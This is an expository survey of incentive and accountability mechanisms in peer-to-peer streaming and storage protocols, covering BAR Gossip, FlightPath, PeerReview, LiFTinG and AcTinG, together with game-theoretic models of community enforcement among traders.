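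The broadcaster, whom everyone trusts, cuts the stream into "updates" of equal size, signs them and sends each one to a few random peers. The other peers must trade for it within ten rounds, after which it expires. Peers sign up before the event and stay until the end. Each creates a public key and a private signing key for the session and gives both to the broadcaster. To limit Sybil attacks, the prototype allowed one identity per internet address.

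### A balanced exchange

In each round, every peer may start one "balanced exchange", in which two peers trade updates one for one. Suppose A has ten updates that B lacks, and B has five that A lacks. Each should send five updates to the other.

A must first find a partner. A selfish peer would like to contact many others, or only those with the most to offer, and in ordinary gossip nobody can tell a biased choice from a random one. In BAR Gossip, A signs the round number and uses the signature as the seed of a pseudo-random number generator, a program that always turns the same seed into the same random-looking numbers. These numbers determine A's partner. Each message has only one valid signature, so A can't keep signing until it gets a partner it likes. B repeats the calculation and trades only if the result is B and A hasn't presented this seed before. Nobody else can produce A's signature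 in advance, so an attacker can't predict whom A will contact.

B might welcome an extra trade that the rules don't allow. Li and colleagues argue that B should still refuse, because neither side could report the other for cheating in such a trade.

The two peers then compare what they have. A sends a hash of its list of updates, B replies with its own list, and A reveals the list behind the hash. Each commits to its list before seeing the other's, so neither can tailor its list to its partner's. Both can now work out that they will trade five updates, the smaller of ten and five.

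If B claimed five more updates than it has, to get all ten of A's, it would later have to sign for a delivery it couldn't make. If it claimed only three, it would get only three. Leaving updates out doesn't save bandwidth, because every list has the same length, an instance of the cost balancing used in BAR-B.

In the third phase, each peer encrypts its five updates and sends them in a signed "briefcase", with a readable list of the contents. A cheating peer could fill the briefcase with garbage. To deter this, an auditor working for the broadcaster asks randomly chosen peers in every round for briefcases they find suspicious. The auditor can open these because each encryption key is a hash of the sender's private key and the seed for that exchange, and the broadcaster has both. If the contents don't match the list, the briefcase proves misbehaviour, and the broadcaster evicts the sender.

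As in BAR-B, a peer with nothing to report must send a dummy message of the same length. The auditor allows enough time for network trouble to pass, then treats peers that still ignore its requests as cheats. The scheme requires trust in the broadcaster, which could forge any peer's signature with the keys it holds.

By the end of this phase both peers have done nearly all of their uploading, but neither can read what it has received until the other sends a short key, the only thing left to withhold. Li and colleagues call this principle delayed gratification. If the updates were sent unencrypted, the peer that got its five first could leave without sending any back.

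In the last phase, A and B exchange these keys. A peer that sends a wrong key commits provable misconduct. A peer that sent garbage can't hide it by sending no key, because its partner will pass the unopened briefcase to the auditor. But a peer that sent the right updates can still withhold its key without leaving any proof, and no protocol between two parties alone can fully prevent this.

BAR Gossip tries to make B lose more by withholding its key than by sending it. If B doesn't send the key, A repeats its request up to a fixed number of times, and B uses bandwidth to receive each one. Suppose B loses 1 unit of utility by sending the key and 0.4 by receiving a request. B then loses 1.4 if it answers the first request, but 1.6 if it ignores four. If B loses much less by downloading than by uploading, the designers can make the requests longer.

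Peers send updates over TCP, which confirms delivery, but they send keys and key requests over UDP, which does not. Li and colleagues assume that a peer blames the network when it receives no key, so it has a reason to ask again. They call the result a "fair enough" exchange.

### What the theorem covers

Li and colleagues prove that following the protocol is a Nash equilibrium when two rational peers take part in a balanced exchange and each tries to maximize its utility from that exchange without regard to any others, present or future.

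The theorem does not cover peers that plan ahead, as the BitTorrent peers that hid pieces from their neighbours did. A short-sighted peer lists every update it has, because a shorter list means a smaller trade, but one that plans ahead might accept a smaller trade now to keep its updates scarce. Hiding updates probably gains little when partners are random and updates soon expire, but Li and colleagues leave such strategies to future work. The theorem also excludes collusion, and its proof assumes that peers value their membership enough to fear eviction.

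Wong and Alvisi, who had both helped design BAR Gossip, identified a weakness in its key exchange in *It's on Me! The Benefit of Altruism in BAR Environments*. Repeating a request uses A's bandwidth as well as B's, so B has to believe that A will really repeat it. The paper models two peers in their last exchange, which is how the peers in the theorem treat every exchange. One peer holds an item that the other wants, and the network sometimes loses messages. In each round, the first peer can send the item, and the second can then ask for it again.

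If the number of rounds is limited and all peers are rational or Byzantine, there is provably no equilibrium in which a rational peer sends the item or asks for it. A peer gains nothing by asking a partner that will never send, or by sending to one that will never ask again. Each peer therefore has a reason to stop before its partner does, so neither starts.

Removing the limit on rounds doesn't help if even a small share of peers are Byzantine and never send, or never stop asking. With every unanswered request, a peer becomes more certain that its partner is Byzantine, until another request is no longer worth sending. BAR Gossip avoids this problem only by assuming that peers always blame the network for missing replies, which Wong and Alvisi call "somewhat implausible".

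Their remedy is to rely on altruistic peers. Suppose A has time to send B one more request. A should send it if the probability that B is altruistic, times the probability that an altruist's answer would arrive, times the value of the answer, is at least what A loses by sending the request. If the answer is worth 100 times that loss and an altruist's answer would arrive half the time, A should ask if it thinks B is at least 2 per cent likely to be altruistic. If rational peers keep asking, their partners have a reason to answer.

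In Wong and Alvisi's simulations, fewer than 10 per cent of peers had to be altruistic on a network that lost 5 per cent of its packets, even if more than half of the others were Byzantine. But the altruists must limit their generosity, because if they answered every request, the system would need an implausibly large share of them, and sometimes no share would be enough.

### Optimistic push

A peer that has fallen behind, through bad luck or a network fault, has little to offer in one-for-one trades and may fall further behind. BAR Gossip therefore adds a second kind of exchange, the "optimistic push", which every peer may also start once per round.

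Suppose A starts a push with B. A sends a list of recent updates it has and a list of older ones it is missing that will soon expire. If B has none of the older updates, it ends the exchange. Otherwise it asks for some of the recent ones, up to a fixed limit, and must send the same number of items back. At least one of these items must be an update that A is missing, but the rest can be junk. If B wants four recent updates and has only one that A needs, it sends that one and three pieces of junk.

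Junk prevents B from getting updates without uploading anything in return, and its size affects B's behaviour. If junk were smaller than a real update, selfish peers would prefer pushes to balanced exchanges because they could upload less for each update they received. If it were the same size, B might send junk even when it had something useful, to keep its own updates scarce. Li and colleagues therefore made junk larger, at 1.39 times the size of an update in their prototype. B then has to upload the equivalent of about 5.2 updates to receive four, and would upload less if it had more useful updates to send.

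No theorem covers the optimistic push, and one of the arguments for honesty in balanced exchanges fails here. B may gain by denying that it has an update, because A will then send B less junk when B starts its own push with A. Li and colleagues instead tested six strategies on a prototype with 45 peers and a video stream of 200 kilobits per second. One peer at a time used each strategy while the others followed the protocol. Jitter is the percentage of rounds in which at least one update missed its deadline.

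| Starts pushes? | Response to others' pushes | Average jitter | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Useful updates where possible (the protocol) | 0.48% | 1.16% |
| Yes | As much junk as allowed | 0.32% | 0.78% |
| Yes | Declines | 11.59% | 6.22% |
| No | Useful updates where possible | 18.10% | 6.08% |
| No | As much junk as allowed | 14.76% | 9.44% |
| No | Declines | 47.94% | 7.52% |

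A viewer clearly benefits from starting pushes and accepting them, but the case for sending useful updates instead of junk is weaker. Sending junk gave slightly less jitter, although the difference is small compared with the variation between measurements. Li and colleagues treat the two strategies as tied on quality and favor the protocol because it used less upload bandwidth, 300 kilobits per second compared with 317 for junk. A viewer with plenty of spare upload capacity would have little reason to care about that difference.

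### Selfish, colluding and malicious viewers

In simulations with 250 peers, obedient peers received over 99 per cent of updates on time even when everyone else was selfish, as long as the selfish peers acted separately.

Li and colleagues then simulated a group of colluders who instantly shared every update among themselves at no cost and refused to take part in pushes. An obedient peer that met a colluder could trade little, because the colluder already had most of the updates it wanted. With 40 per cent of peers colluding, the others still received over 95 per cent of updates. With 50 per cent colluding, the others received 93 per cent of updates on average, which Li and colleagues considered unusable.

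*On Tracking Freeriders in Gossip Protocols* (Guerraoui, Huguenin and colleagues, 2009) describes a different kind of collusion. It calls the optimistic component the "Achilles' heel" of such protocols, because a group of peers could collect updates through pushes, send a little junk in return and then share the updates among themselves. The paper also criticizes BAR Gossip's heavy use of cryptography and cites another research group's finding that it collapses beyond a certain size.

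Guerraoui and colleagues instead have peers check whether others pass data on, and blame those that don't. Because lost messages can also bring blame on honest peers, the system adjusts scores for expected losses so that honest peers average zero. It punishes only peers whose scores fall below a threshold. This method judges missing messages statistically, as BitTorrent does by measuring rates, but Guerraoui and colleagues reported only preliminary results.

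The malicious peers in Li and colleagues' tests also abandoned exchanges partway through. In a balanced exchange, the attacker claims to have exactly the updates its partner lacks and to lack all those its partner has, so the two agree on the largest possible trade. The partner uploads its briefcase, and the attacker sends nothing more. The partner has wasted a large upload but has no proof of misbehaviour, because the attacker never signed a false briefcase. When asked to join a push, an attacker requests as many updates as it can and then stops in the same way.

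Exchanging hashes before lists should make it hard to match a partner's list so exactly, so the test gave attackers more power than they would normally have. Peers also kept no record of partners who wasted their time, though such a record would have been of little use with random selection. Random selection also limits the damage, because each attacker can start only one exchange of each kind per round.

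When 20 per cent of the prototype's peers were malicious, peers that followed the protocol received over 93 per cent of updates on time, barely above the level that Li and colleagues called unusable in the collusion test. The video became unwatchable when 30 per cent of peers were malicious, or 10 per cent for peers that didn't start pushes.

### The lotus-eater attack

An attacker can also do damage by giving some peers everything they need. These peers then have no reason to trade, so the peers they would have served receive too little. In *The Lotus-Eater Attack*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2008) named this attack after the sailors in the *Odyssey* who eat the lotus and stop wanting to go home.

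Kash and colleagues simulated the attack on BAR Gossip with 250 peers. The attacker tried to supply 70 per cent of the peers, including its own, and gave nothing to the rest, the isolated peers. The stream counted as usable if the isolated peers received more than 93 per cent of updates. For comparison, they also simulated a "crash" attack, in which the attacker's peers did nothing. The table shows the share of peers the attacker had to control to make the stream unusable for the isolated peers, first with the normal limit of two updates per push and then with a limit of ten.

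| Attack | Two updates per push | Ten updates per push |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 42% | – |
| Gifts only during exchanges that the protocol allows | 22% | 40% |
| Instant gifts to any chosen peer | 4% | 15% |

The lowest figure assumes that the attacker can get round the rules on choosing partners. Even then, it is surprising that an attacker with 4 per cent of the peers could give away enough of the stream to disrupt trading. In these simulations the broadcaster sent each update to 12 peers, so the attacker had only about 39 per cent of the updates to give away (1 − 0.96¹², the probability that at least one of the 12 peers belonged to the attacker). Li and colleagues list 25 initial copies for their own simulations, which should make peers less dependent on trading, so the thresholds might be higher there.

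The 22 per cent attack is more realistic, but each of the attacker's machines needs enough upload capacity to supply several peers per round, whereas a crash attack needs almost none. An attacker with that much bandwidth can also keep changing which peers it isolates, so that everyone's video fails from time to time.

A peer that stops trading because it has everything it needs is following the protocol, so an isolated peer has nobody to accuse. The attacker breaks the rules by giving too much. The signed messages prove this, but only the peer that received the excess has them, and a rational peer won't report a benefactor. Kash and colleagues suggest that altruistic peers could report the attacker. With enough altruists in the group, the peers it controls would soon be evicted.

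They also tested ways to make peers more generous. Larger pushes help, as the table shows, but honest peers then receive more junk, which may discourage them from using pushes. Malicious peers can also waste more of their partners' bandwidth. A milder change let peers give one update more than they received, as long as they received at least one. Together with a limit of four updates per push, this raised the share of peers the attacker needed for the 22 per cent attack by almost half.

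Any protocol is open to this attack if its peers stop serving others once they have all they need, as is common in systems built on reciprocity. A BitTorrent swarm may even benefit from the attack, because most downloaders take more than they give and the attacker has to add bandwidth of its own. But if only one peer holds a rare file, an attacker who can satisfy that peer may cut everyone else off from the file. Systems in which peers earn a currency are harder to attack on a large scale, because the attacker would have to give many peers enough money that they stop working, and there may not be that much money in circulation.

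### FlightPath: allowing small gains from cheating

BAR Gossip leaves peers few choices so that selfish ones have few ways to cheat. As a result, a peer can't avoid a partner that is overloaded or silent, and nobody can join after the stream starts. *FlightPath* (Li, Clement and colleagues, 2008) gave up strict equilibrium for more flexibility. It aims for an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no peer can improve its utility by more than a fraction ε by deviating alone. It sets ε at one tenth, on the assumption that a smaller gain wouldn't justify the effort of writing or installing different software and the risk that it might be faulty or malicious.

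FlightPath keeps the four phases of the balanced exchange but relaxes the rules around them:

- A peer chooses its partner from a small set that others can verify, and reserves the trade in advance. If one candidate is busy or has left, it tries another.
- The source turns each round's 50 updates into 100 coded blocks, any 50 of which are enough to rebuild the originals. Two partners are therefore less likely to send a peer the same thing.
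- Trades no longer have to balance exactly. What a peer has sent to each partner and received from it must stay within 10 per cent of each other over time, so long-standing partners can help each other through a bad round.
- A peer that notices it is falling behind can start extra trades.

Newcomers can trade immediately, before they appear on the official membership list. FlightPath sorts them into groups by when they joined, and they mostly contact peers in their own group or the one before it. This limits the load on the original members however many peers join. When up to 400 peers joined 50 existing members at the same moment, none of the original 50 missed any video.

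The main test sent a stream of 200 kilobits per second to 517 peers for an hour. Of these, 98 per cent received every packet, and the worst-off peer missed six seconds, all in the first minute. Peers uploaded about 250 kilobits per second on average. The stream survived when 70 per cent of peers left suddenly, but not when 75 per cent did. When over a third of the group was replaced every minute, peers that stayed for more than about ten minutes still had very little jitter, but newcomers waited unacceptably long for a reliable stream.

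Li and colleagues also tested malicious peers that behaved well for 100 rounds, then started and accepted as many trades as they could and dropped out of each one after comparing lists. No honest peer missed any video when 10 per cent of the group did this, but some missed video at 12 per cent. Honest peers could make up for the failed trades by choosing other partners and starting extra trades, without needing evidence against the attackers.

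Since honest peers already receive a nearly perfect stream, a cheat can gain only by uploading less. Let *c* be the value of the stream divided by the cost of uploading, and *s* the share of that cost that a cheat avoids. An honest peer's net benefit is then *c* − 1, measured in units of its upload cost, so the relative gain from cheating is

ε = *s*/(*c* − 1).

The 10 per cent allowance lets a cheat send one update for every 1.1 it receives. With the prototype's settings, a cheat that also avoided every unnecessary upload, through perfect luck or cleverness, would still have to upload about 193 kilobits per second, just under a quarter less than the usual 250. It would therefore gain at most a tenth if viewers valued the stream at 3.36 times their upload cost or more. If they valued it at only twice the cost, the cheat could gain nearly 24 per cent.

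This analysis no longer assumes that peers think about one exchange at a time, but it does assume that they ignore small gains. Wong and Alvisi worry about "penny pinching" peers that would take even a small saving. To do so, users might only have to install a finished program, as with BitThief and BitTyrant. In FlightPath, a peer that withholds its last key saves almost nothing, but its partner can't use any of the updates it has just traded for. If enough peers did this, the stream would fail even though none of them had gained as much as 10%.

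## PeerReview: signed logs, audits and the node that does not answer

A FlightPath peer that withholds its last key leaves no evidence for an outsider to examine. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) proposes that every peer keep a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives, which other peers regularly check. BAR-B and BAR Gossip needed a separate proof of misbehaviour for each kind of cheating. PeerReview works with any deterministic program (one that always gives the same outputs for the same inputs), so it can catch cheating that nobody foresaw. Each peer must have one signing key tied to a lasting identity.

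### The log and its witnesses

A peer may add entries to its log but never change them. Each entry has a sequence number *s*, a type *t* (such as SEND or RECV) and a content *c*. It also has a hash, which the peer calculates from the entry and the previous hash:

*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *s*ₖ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ H(*c*ₖ)).

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the values end to end. Changing one entry changes its hash and every later one.

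An "authenticator" is the sequence number and hash of a log entry, signed by the peer that keeps the log. The signature commits the peer to everything in its log up to that entry. Each message carries the sender's authenticator for its SEND entry, and the receiver must return an acknowledgement with an authenticator for its RECV entry. Each side can then prove that the other logged the message. A RECV entry must include the sender's authenticator, so a peer can't invent messages it never received.

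Every peer has several other peers as its witnesses, and whoever receives an authenticator forwards it to the signer's witnesses. They use it in three ways:

1. They look for forked logs. Suppose a server has 10 units of storage and promises 8 to one client and 5 to another. It could keep two logs, each showing only one of the promises. A witness takes the earliest and latest authenticators it has from the server and demands every entry in between. No single chain of hashes can match what both clients received.
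2. They replay the log. A witness starts its own copy of the program from a recent snapshot of the peer's state, feeds it the logged inputs and compares its outputs with the logged ones.
3. They collect the authenticators that the peer received from others and send them to those peers' witnesses, in case the peer was hiding a partner's misconduct.

A fork or a wrong output is a proof of misbehaviour, because anyone can repeat the check.

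### Denying that a message arrived

Suppose A sends B piece 41 of a video stream, and B's program should forward it to C. If B behaves, its log looks like this, with the hashes shortened to two characters:

| Entry | Type | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | SEND | Piece 40 to C | 5c |
| 12 | RECV | Piece 41 from A | a7 |
| 13 | SEND | Piece 41 to C | 3e |

B's acknowledgement to A includes the signed pair (12, a7), which A forwards to B's witnesses. If B wants to avoid the upload to C, it has four options:

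| What B does | What follows |
|---|---|
| Logs piece 41 but doesn't send it on | In the replay, the program sends piece 41 to C. B's log contains no such message, so the witness can prove misconduct. |
| Logs entry 13 without sending anything | B has no acknowledgement from C. The protocol then requires B to give the message to C's witnesses, who deliver it. |
| Acknowledges piece 41, then deletes entry 12 and denies receiving it | B's next event becomes entry 12, with a hash of, say, d1. B has already signed a7, so the witness can prove that B altered its log. |
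| Never acknowledges piece 41 | A has no signature from B. A gives the message to B's witnesses, who forward it to B and wait. |

In the first row, B's failure to send anything to C is an omission, but it still produces proof against B, because B signed for the message that required it to send something. PeerReview could likewise catch the BitTorrent peers that hid pieces from their neighbours, if the protocol required peers to announce every piece.

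In the last row, the witnesses' message is a "challenge". If B acknowledges it, one of the other rows applies. If B refuses to show its log, a witness issues another kind of challenge by publishing two authenticators that B has signed, which show anyone that B must have the entries between them. If B answers neither kind of challenge, the witnesses have no proof against it.

### Exposed or only suspected

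PeerReview therefore has two verdicts. A peer is permanently "exposed" to those who hold proof of its misbehaviour, and "suspected" only while it leaves a challenge unanswered.

Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees, in which a "correct" peer is one that follows the protocol:

- If misconduct affects a correct peer, every correct peer eventually exposes the culprit or an accomplice, or suspects one of them forever. A peer that never acknowledges a correct peer's message ends up under permanent suspicion.
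- No correct peer ever exposes another correct peer or suspects it forever.

The first guarantee includes accomplices because the only peer that saw the original offence may itself be dishonest. Under the second, an honest peer can defend itself against any accusation by producing its log or acknowledging the message, even if it has already done so.

PeerReview cannot expose a silent peer, because it assumes only that a message eventually arrives if the sender repeats it often enough. If B's witnesses exposed B after an hour of silence, they would also expose an honest B whose connection had failed for two hours. With a longer deadline, a long enough breakdown would still expose an honest peer.

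A silent node can be conclusively judged faulty only if there is a guaranteed limit on how late messages can be. BAR-B assumed that honest members could always answer within a week, and it evicted any member that didn't. Lewis-Pye and colleagues faced the same problem with protocols that keep a common record. If a protocol guarantees only that it will eventually confirm a transaction, no delay, however long, proves that it has broken the guarantee, so they study protocols that must meet a deadline.

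Suspicion still harms a peer, because correct peers stop dealing with it until it answers. Peers eventually delete old log entries, and this leaves a small loophole through which a suspected peer may become trusted again. However, Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping entries for months, and the peer would have to stay silent all that time.

Both verdicts concern departures from the program, which are not always what users mean by cheating. If a storage program lets its users offer no space, a free rider who offers none has broken no rule. Conversely, an innocent owner may be running a faulty program. Replays uncovered timing bugs in the email system described below, because the bugs appeared in either the original run or the replay but not both. Haeberlen and colleagues count this as an extra benefit, but PeerReview would expose the owner of such a machine.

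### Three applications and the price of auditing

Haeberlen and colleagues added PeerReview to three existing kinds of system, including overlay multicast, in which viewers forward a stream to one another along fixed routes. A source sent 300 kilobits per second to 100 viewers, one of them a free rider, and each viewer had two witnesses. When the free rider forwarded nothing, PeerReview exposed it and the others stopped serving it. When it forwarded data only after its witnesses had challenged it, it still received most of the stream on time. But this delay was unprofitable even without proof of misbehavior, because the free rider eventually forwarded everything and also had to answer the challenges, so it uploaded more than an honest viewer.

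ePOST, a peer-to-peer email service, stores messages on its users' machines. In one test, three faulty peers held all the immediately available copies of an item and claimed that it didn't exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer, even though the peer that stored the item and the one that asked for it were never online together. To measure the overhead, Haeberlen and colleagues replayed a day of traffic from a real group of 25 users. With five witnesses per peer, average traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

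The network file system consisted of four servers that audited one another. Signing and checking messages added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request, which matters on an office network but hardly at all over the internet. Each server had two witnesses, so it had to replay the requests of two others as well as handle its own, which cut the number of requests it could serve to about a third. Postponing audits to quiet periods let the servers run at nearly full speed during short bursts of requests.

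The number of witnesses, *w*, largely determines these costs. Processing and audit traffic grow in proportion to *w*. The traffic for detecting forks grows with *w*², because each of a peer's witnesses must pass authenticators to all the witnesses of that peer's partners.

Detection is certain only if every faulty peer has at least one witness that is not faulty. If a tenth of the peers may be faulty, a system of 130 needs 13 witnesses per peer to guarantee this. Haeberlen and colleagues estimate that ePOST could support at most about that many on a 512-kilobit uplink. Accepting a tiny risk of failure makes much larger systems possible. With ten randomly chosen witnesses, the chance that all of them are faulty is 0.1¹⁰, so even among 10,000 peers, the chance that any peer has only faulty witnesses is about one in a million. If peers also forward only a random sample of authenticators, ePOST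 could grow beyond 10,000 peers, according to an extrapolation from the 25-user test.

Spreading evidence still takes a lot of communication in newer designs. *Scalable Accountability* (2026), which studies protocols for agreeing on a common record, criticizes a general method of making these protocols accountable because it requires every machine to send the evidence to every other machine.

### The selfish witness

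PeerReview needs at least one witness that does its job, but witnesses gain nothing from auditing. In the ePOST test with five witnesses, PeerReview generated more than three quarters of each peer's traffic. A selfish witness could avoid much of this traffic by skipping its audits and reporting that everybody had passed.

*Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) finds an extreme case of this in Shelby, a design for a storage network whose providers audit one another. If nobody checks the audits, the only equilibrium in which providers don't randomize their behaviour is one where nobody stores anything or audits anyone, and everybody reports that all audits were successful. Shelby's remedy is to verify occasional audits on a blockchain. These checks are expensive, but with suitable rewards and financial penalties, a few are enough to make honest storage and auditing worthwhile.

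Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014), in *FullReview*, instead have the peers check the auditors. Lena Cota (2017), in *Addressing Selfishness in the Design of Cooperative Systems*, describes how this works:

1. The peer under audit has to request the audit itself. It does so because it needs a certificate of correctness to deal with other peers.
2. It sends each witness's verdict to that witness's own witnesses, who repeat the audit.
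3. If most of them reach a different verdict, they expose the witness and the system evicts it.

Diarra and colleagues prove that following this protocol is a Nash equilibrium. They tested it on a multicast system and on onion routing, a method of anonymous communication, and report only a small overhead compared with PeerReview.

The proof assumes that selfish peers stay in the system for a long time, do not collude and never take any risk of being caught. It does not cover a peer who would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of eviction to save bandwidth. A Nash equilibrium also does not determine what happens if everyone deviates. If all witnesses skipped their audits and certified everybody, their verdicts would agree, and step 3 would expose nobody. Shelby's blockchain checks are meant to prevent this.

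Lost messages create a further difficulty. *A Framework for the Design Configuration of Accountable Selfish-Resilient Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Lena Cota, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2015) tests FullReview on a live stream, with up to half the peers selfish and up to 5 per cent of messages lost. Harsher punishments reduced selfish behaviour but evicted more correct peers. Two moderate settings kept both rates below 10 per cent, a generous limit for wrongful evictions. None of the audit intervals then tried kept total traffic within the target of 1 megabit per second for a 600-kilobit stream.

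### LiFTinG: blame without signatures

Replaying logs is awkward for gossip because each peer keeps choosing new partners at random. In 2009 Guerraoui and colleagues argued that PeerReview could not handle such programs. Haeberlen and colleagues had suggested recording the seed of the random number generator so that a replay would produce the same choices, but a peer could still pick a seed that suited it. BAR Gossip had prevented this by deriving the seed from a signature.

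LiFTinG, first presented in 2010, avoids signatures and replays altogether. Guerraoui, Huguenin and colleagues (2014), in *Tracking Freeriders in Gossip-Based Content Dissemination Systems*, describe it for a stream in which peers give without expecting anything back. In each round, a peer offers its new pieces to *f* random others and sends them what they request. Its partners check two things:

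- A peer that requested pieces blames the supplier for any that don't arrive.
- A peer that supplied pieces asks the recipient for the names of the *f* peers to which it offered them next. It then asks those peers for confirmation and adds one point of blame for each missing or negative answer. If the recipient gives no list, it gets *f* points.

Other peers add up the blame and expel anyone whose score falls below a threshold.

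Lost messages also produce a lot of blame. With *f* = 12, four pieces per request and 7 per cent of messages lost, an honest peer receives an average of 73 points of blame per round. LiFTinG corrects for this by adding the expected amount back to every score. In a simulation with 10,000 peers, the threshold kept wrongful expulsions below 1 per cent. After 50 rounds, it caught 65 per cent of peers that cut each part of their contribution by 5 per cent, and over 99 per cent of those that cut each part by 10 per cent.

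A test on 300 PlanetLab machines was less favourable. A tenth of the peers were free riders that uploaded about 30 per cent less than they should have. After 30 seconds, LiFTinG had expelled 86 per cent of them, along with 12 per cent of the honest peers. That amounts to about 26 free riders and 32 honest peers, so more than half of those expelled were honest.

Guerraoui and colleagues explain that most of these honest peers had poor connections and should not have been allowed to join. The correction uses the same average loss for every peer, which was 4 per cent in this test. A peer with a worse connection therefore gets too much blame in every round, and watching it for longer doesn't correct the error. LiFTinG cannot distinguish peers that refuse to upload from those that are unable to.

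Colluding peers can confirm one another's false claims. LiFTinG limits this by measuring how evenly a peer has spread its offers, using entropy, a number that is highest when no partner appears twice. The maximum for 600 offers is 9.23. Honest peers in the simulation scored between 9.11 and 9.21, and LiFTinG expels anyone below 8.95. Guerraoui and colleagues calculate that a peer with 25 accomplices can still direct 15 per cent of its offers to them without being caught, compared with 0.25 per cent if it chose partners at random in a system of 10,000.

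LiFTinG also assumes that free riders don't falsely accuse honest peers, because expelling contributors would harm everybody's stream. This reasoning doesn't apply to a malicious peer.

### AcTinG: fewer audits with better evidence

*AcTinG* (Ben Mokhtar, Decouchant and Quéma, 2014) uses PeerReview's signed logs but makes audits rare. A formula that others can verify determines each peer's partners and which new partners it must audit, so a selfish peer can't skip audits unnoticed. In the tests, peers audited 5 per cent of their new partners.

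AcTinG is designed to make collusion pointless as well as risky. Suppose B secretly gets a piece from an accomplice. B keeps it out of the log, because logging it would oblige B to offer it to others. The next honest partner doesn't see the piece in B's log, so sends it again. B has now downloaded it twice and must offer it to others anyway. In the tests, colluders used extra bandwidth on these duplicates equal to 34 per cent of the stream's bandwidth in groups of two, and 67 per cent in groups of 50.

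Two colluders who are official partners can do better by falsifying their log entries about what they offered each other, but an audit of either would reveal the mismatch. With the test settings, each meets about 12 new partners before the entries expire. If a tenth of all peers belong to the colluding group, each meeting carries a 4.5 per cent chance of an audit by an outsider. Over their 24 meetings, the chance that at least one colluder is audited is 1 − 0.955²⁴, or about 67 per cent. Ben Mokhtar and colleagues put the risk at 60 per cent and the long-term saving at only 3 per cent.

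In a comparison of BAR Gossip, LiFTinG and AcTinG, 400 peers watched a 300-kilobit stream while up to 60 per cent of them colluded. Honest peers missed as many as 98 per cent of updates with BAR Gossip and 72 per cent with LiFTinG, but none with AcTinG. LiFTinG's threshold was set to avoid wrongful expulsions in this comparison. Tightening it enough to expel 20 per cent of the colluders also expelled 43 per cent of the honest peers.

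| | LiFTinG | AcTinG |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Unsigned reports, added into a score | Signed logs |
| Detection | 86% of free riders within 30 seconds | About 60% of false entries by two colluding partners |
| Honest peers wrongly expelled | 12% in the same test | None, according to the protocol's guarantee |
| Extra traffic | Up to 8% for routine checks | About 45% in a simulation of 500 peers |

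The detection rates measure different things, and the test conditions differed too. LiFTinG ran on PlanetLab, where messages got lost on the internet. AcTinG ran on a research cluster, whose network was probably more reliable, although Ben Mokhtar and colleagues limited its speed to 1 megabit per second.

AcTinG is meant never to expel a correct peer, but it does remove peers that stay silent too long. If B doesn't answer A, A asks B's other partners to contact B. If B doesn't answer them within a set time either, they sign statements saying so, and A sends these to the source, which removes B from the membership list. To discourage false alarms, AcTinG makes reporting a silent partner more work than dealing with it normally. But an honest viewer whose connection fails for long enough is still removed, just as a selfish one would be. PeerReview avoided this problem by never exposing a silent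 peer.

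## Trading communities: whether victims report a cheat

LiFTinG, AcTinG and most reputation systems depend on peers reporting partners that failed them. Economists have studied the same problem in trading communities without courts, asking whether a victim gains anything by reporting a cheat. Their models leave out most engineering details, which makes it easier to prove what selfish traders will do.

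### Punishing strangers for what others did

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can cooperate even when nobody can report a cheat. Its traders meet in random pairs, don't recognize one another and see only what happens in their own exchanges. Each trader sends until it withholds or a partner withholds from it, and from then on it withholds from everyone. One act of cheating therefore spreads withholding through the community, and fear of starting that spread deters traders from cheating first.

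In this example, six traders trade in pairs with the payoffs used earlier. Each trader in a pair gets 2 if both send and 0 if neither does. If only one sends, the sender gets −1 and the other gets 3. Trader A cheats trader B in round 1.

| Round | Pairs | What happens | Still willing to send | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B, C–D, E–F | A withholds from B | C, D, E, F | 3 |
| 2 | A–C, B–D, E–F | A withholds from C, and B from D | E, F | 3 |
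| 3 | A–B, C–E, D–F | A and B both withhold; C withholds from E, and D from F | Nobody | 0 |
| 4 | Any | Nobody sends | Nobody | 0 |

A gains 1 in each of the first two rounds and loses 2 in every later one. Other pairings would spread the infection faster or more slowly, so A has to consider the average. Let V₂ and V₄ be what a withholding trader can expect from now on when two or four of the six, including itself, are withholding. Two withholders meet each other with probability 1/5. Otherwise each infects a partner, and the number rises to four. From there, the last two senders meet each other with probability 1/5, and otherwise all trade stops. This gives

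V₄ = 1.2 + 0.2δV₄ and V₂ = 2.4 + δ(0.2V₂ + 0.8V₄).

Cheating is worth 3 + δV₂ and honesty is worth 2/(1 − δ), so honesty is the better choice if δ is at least about 0.61. For two traders who met in every round, a δ of one third was enough, because the victim could retaliate immediately.

The scheme also needs B to withhold from D, who has done B no harm. Withholding saves B 1, but it creates another withholder whom B may meet later. In this group of six, sending to D would bring B at most 0.96 in later payoffs, less than the 1 saved by withholding, so B follows the rule. In a group of eight, sending is worth more than 1 once δ exceeds about 0.98, so a very patient B would keep sending, and A would have little to fear from cheating B.

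Kandori's proof avoids this problem by assuming that a trader loses a great deal by sending to a partner that withholds. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, points out that this loss must become implausibly large as the community grows. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made the punishment milder instead. After each round, all traders see the same random number, and if it is high enough, there is an amnesty in which they forget the past and start sending again. With eight traders and a δ of 0.99, a 34 per cent chance of amnesty after each round makes punishment last about three rounds on average, which is just enough to deter A. B no longer gains by slowing the infection, since an amnesty will probably end it soon anyway.

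Ellison also showed that patient traders don't need the shared random number. They can treat the rounds as, say, 20 separate games played in rotation, so that cheating in one game has no effect on the other 19. Each game is then played only once every 20 rounds, which lowers its effective discount factor from 0.99 to 0.82.

### One lost message and one permanent defector

An infection can start without any cheating. If the network loses 1 per cent of messages, six honest traders will lose their first message after about 17 rounds on average. The trader that was expecting it starts withholding, and without an amnesty the whole community stops cooperating three or four rounds later. Two tit-for-tat players lasted about 150 rounds at the same loss rate. With Ellison's amnesties, the traders recover from each error, so they can cooperate most of the time as long as errors are rare.

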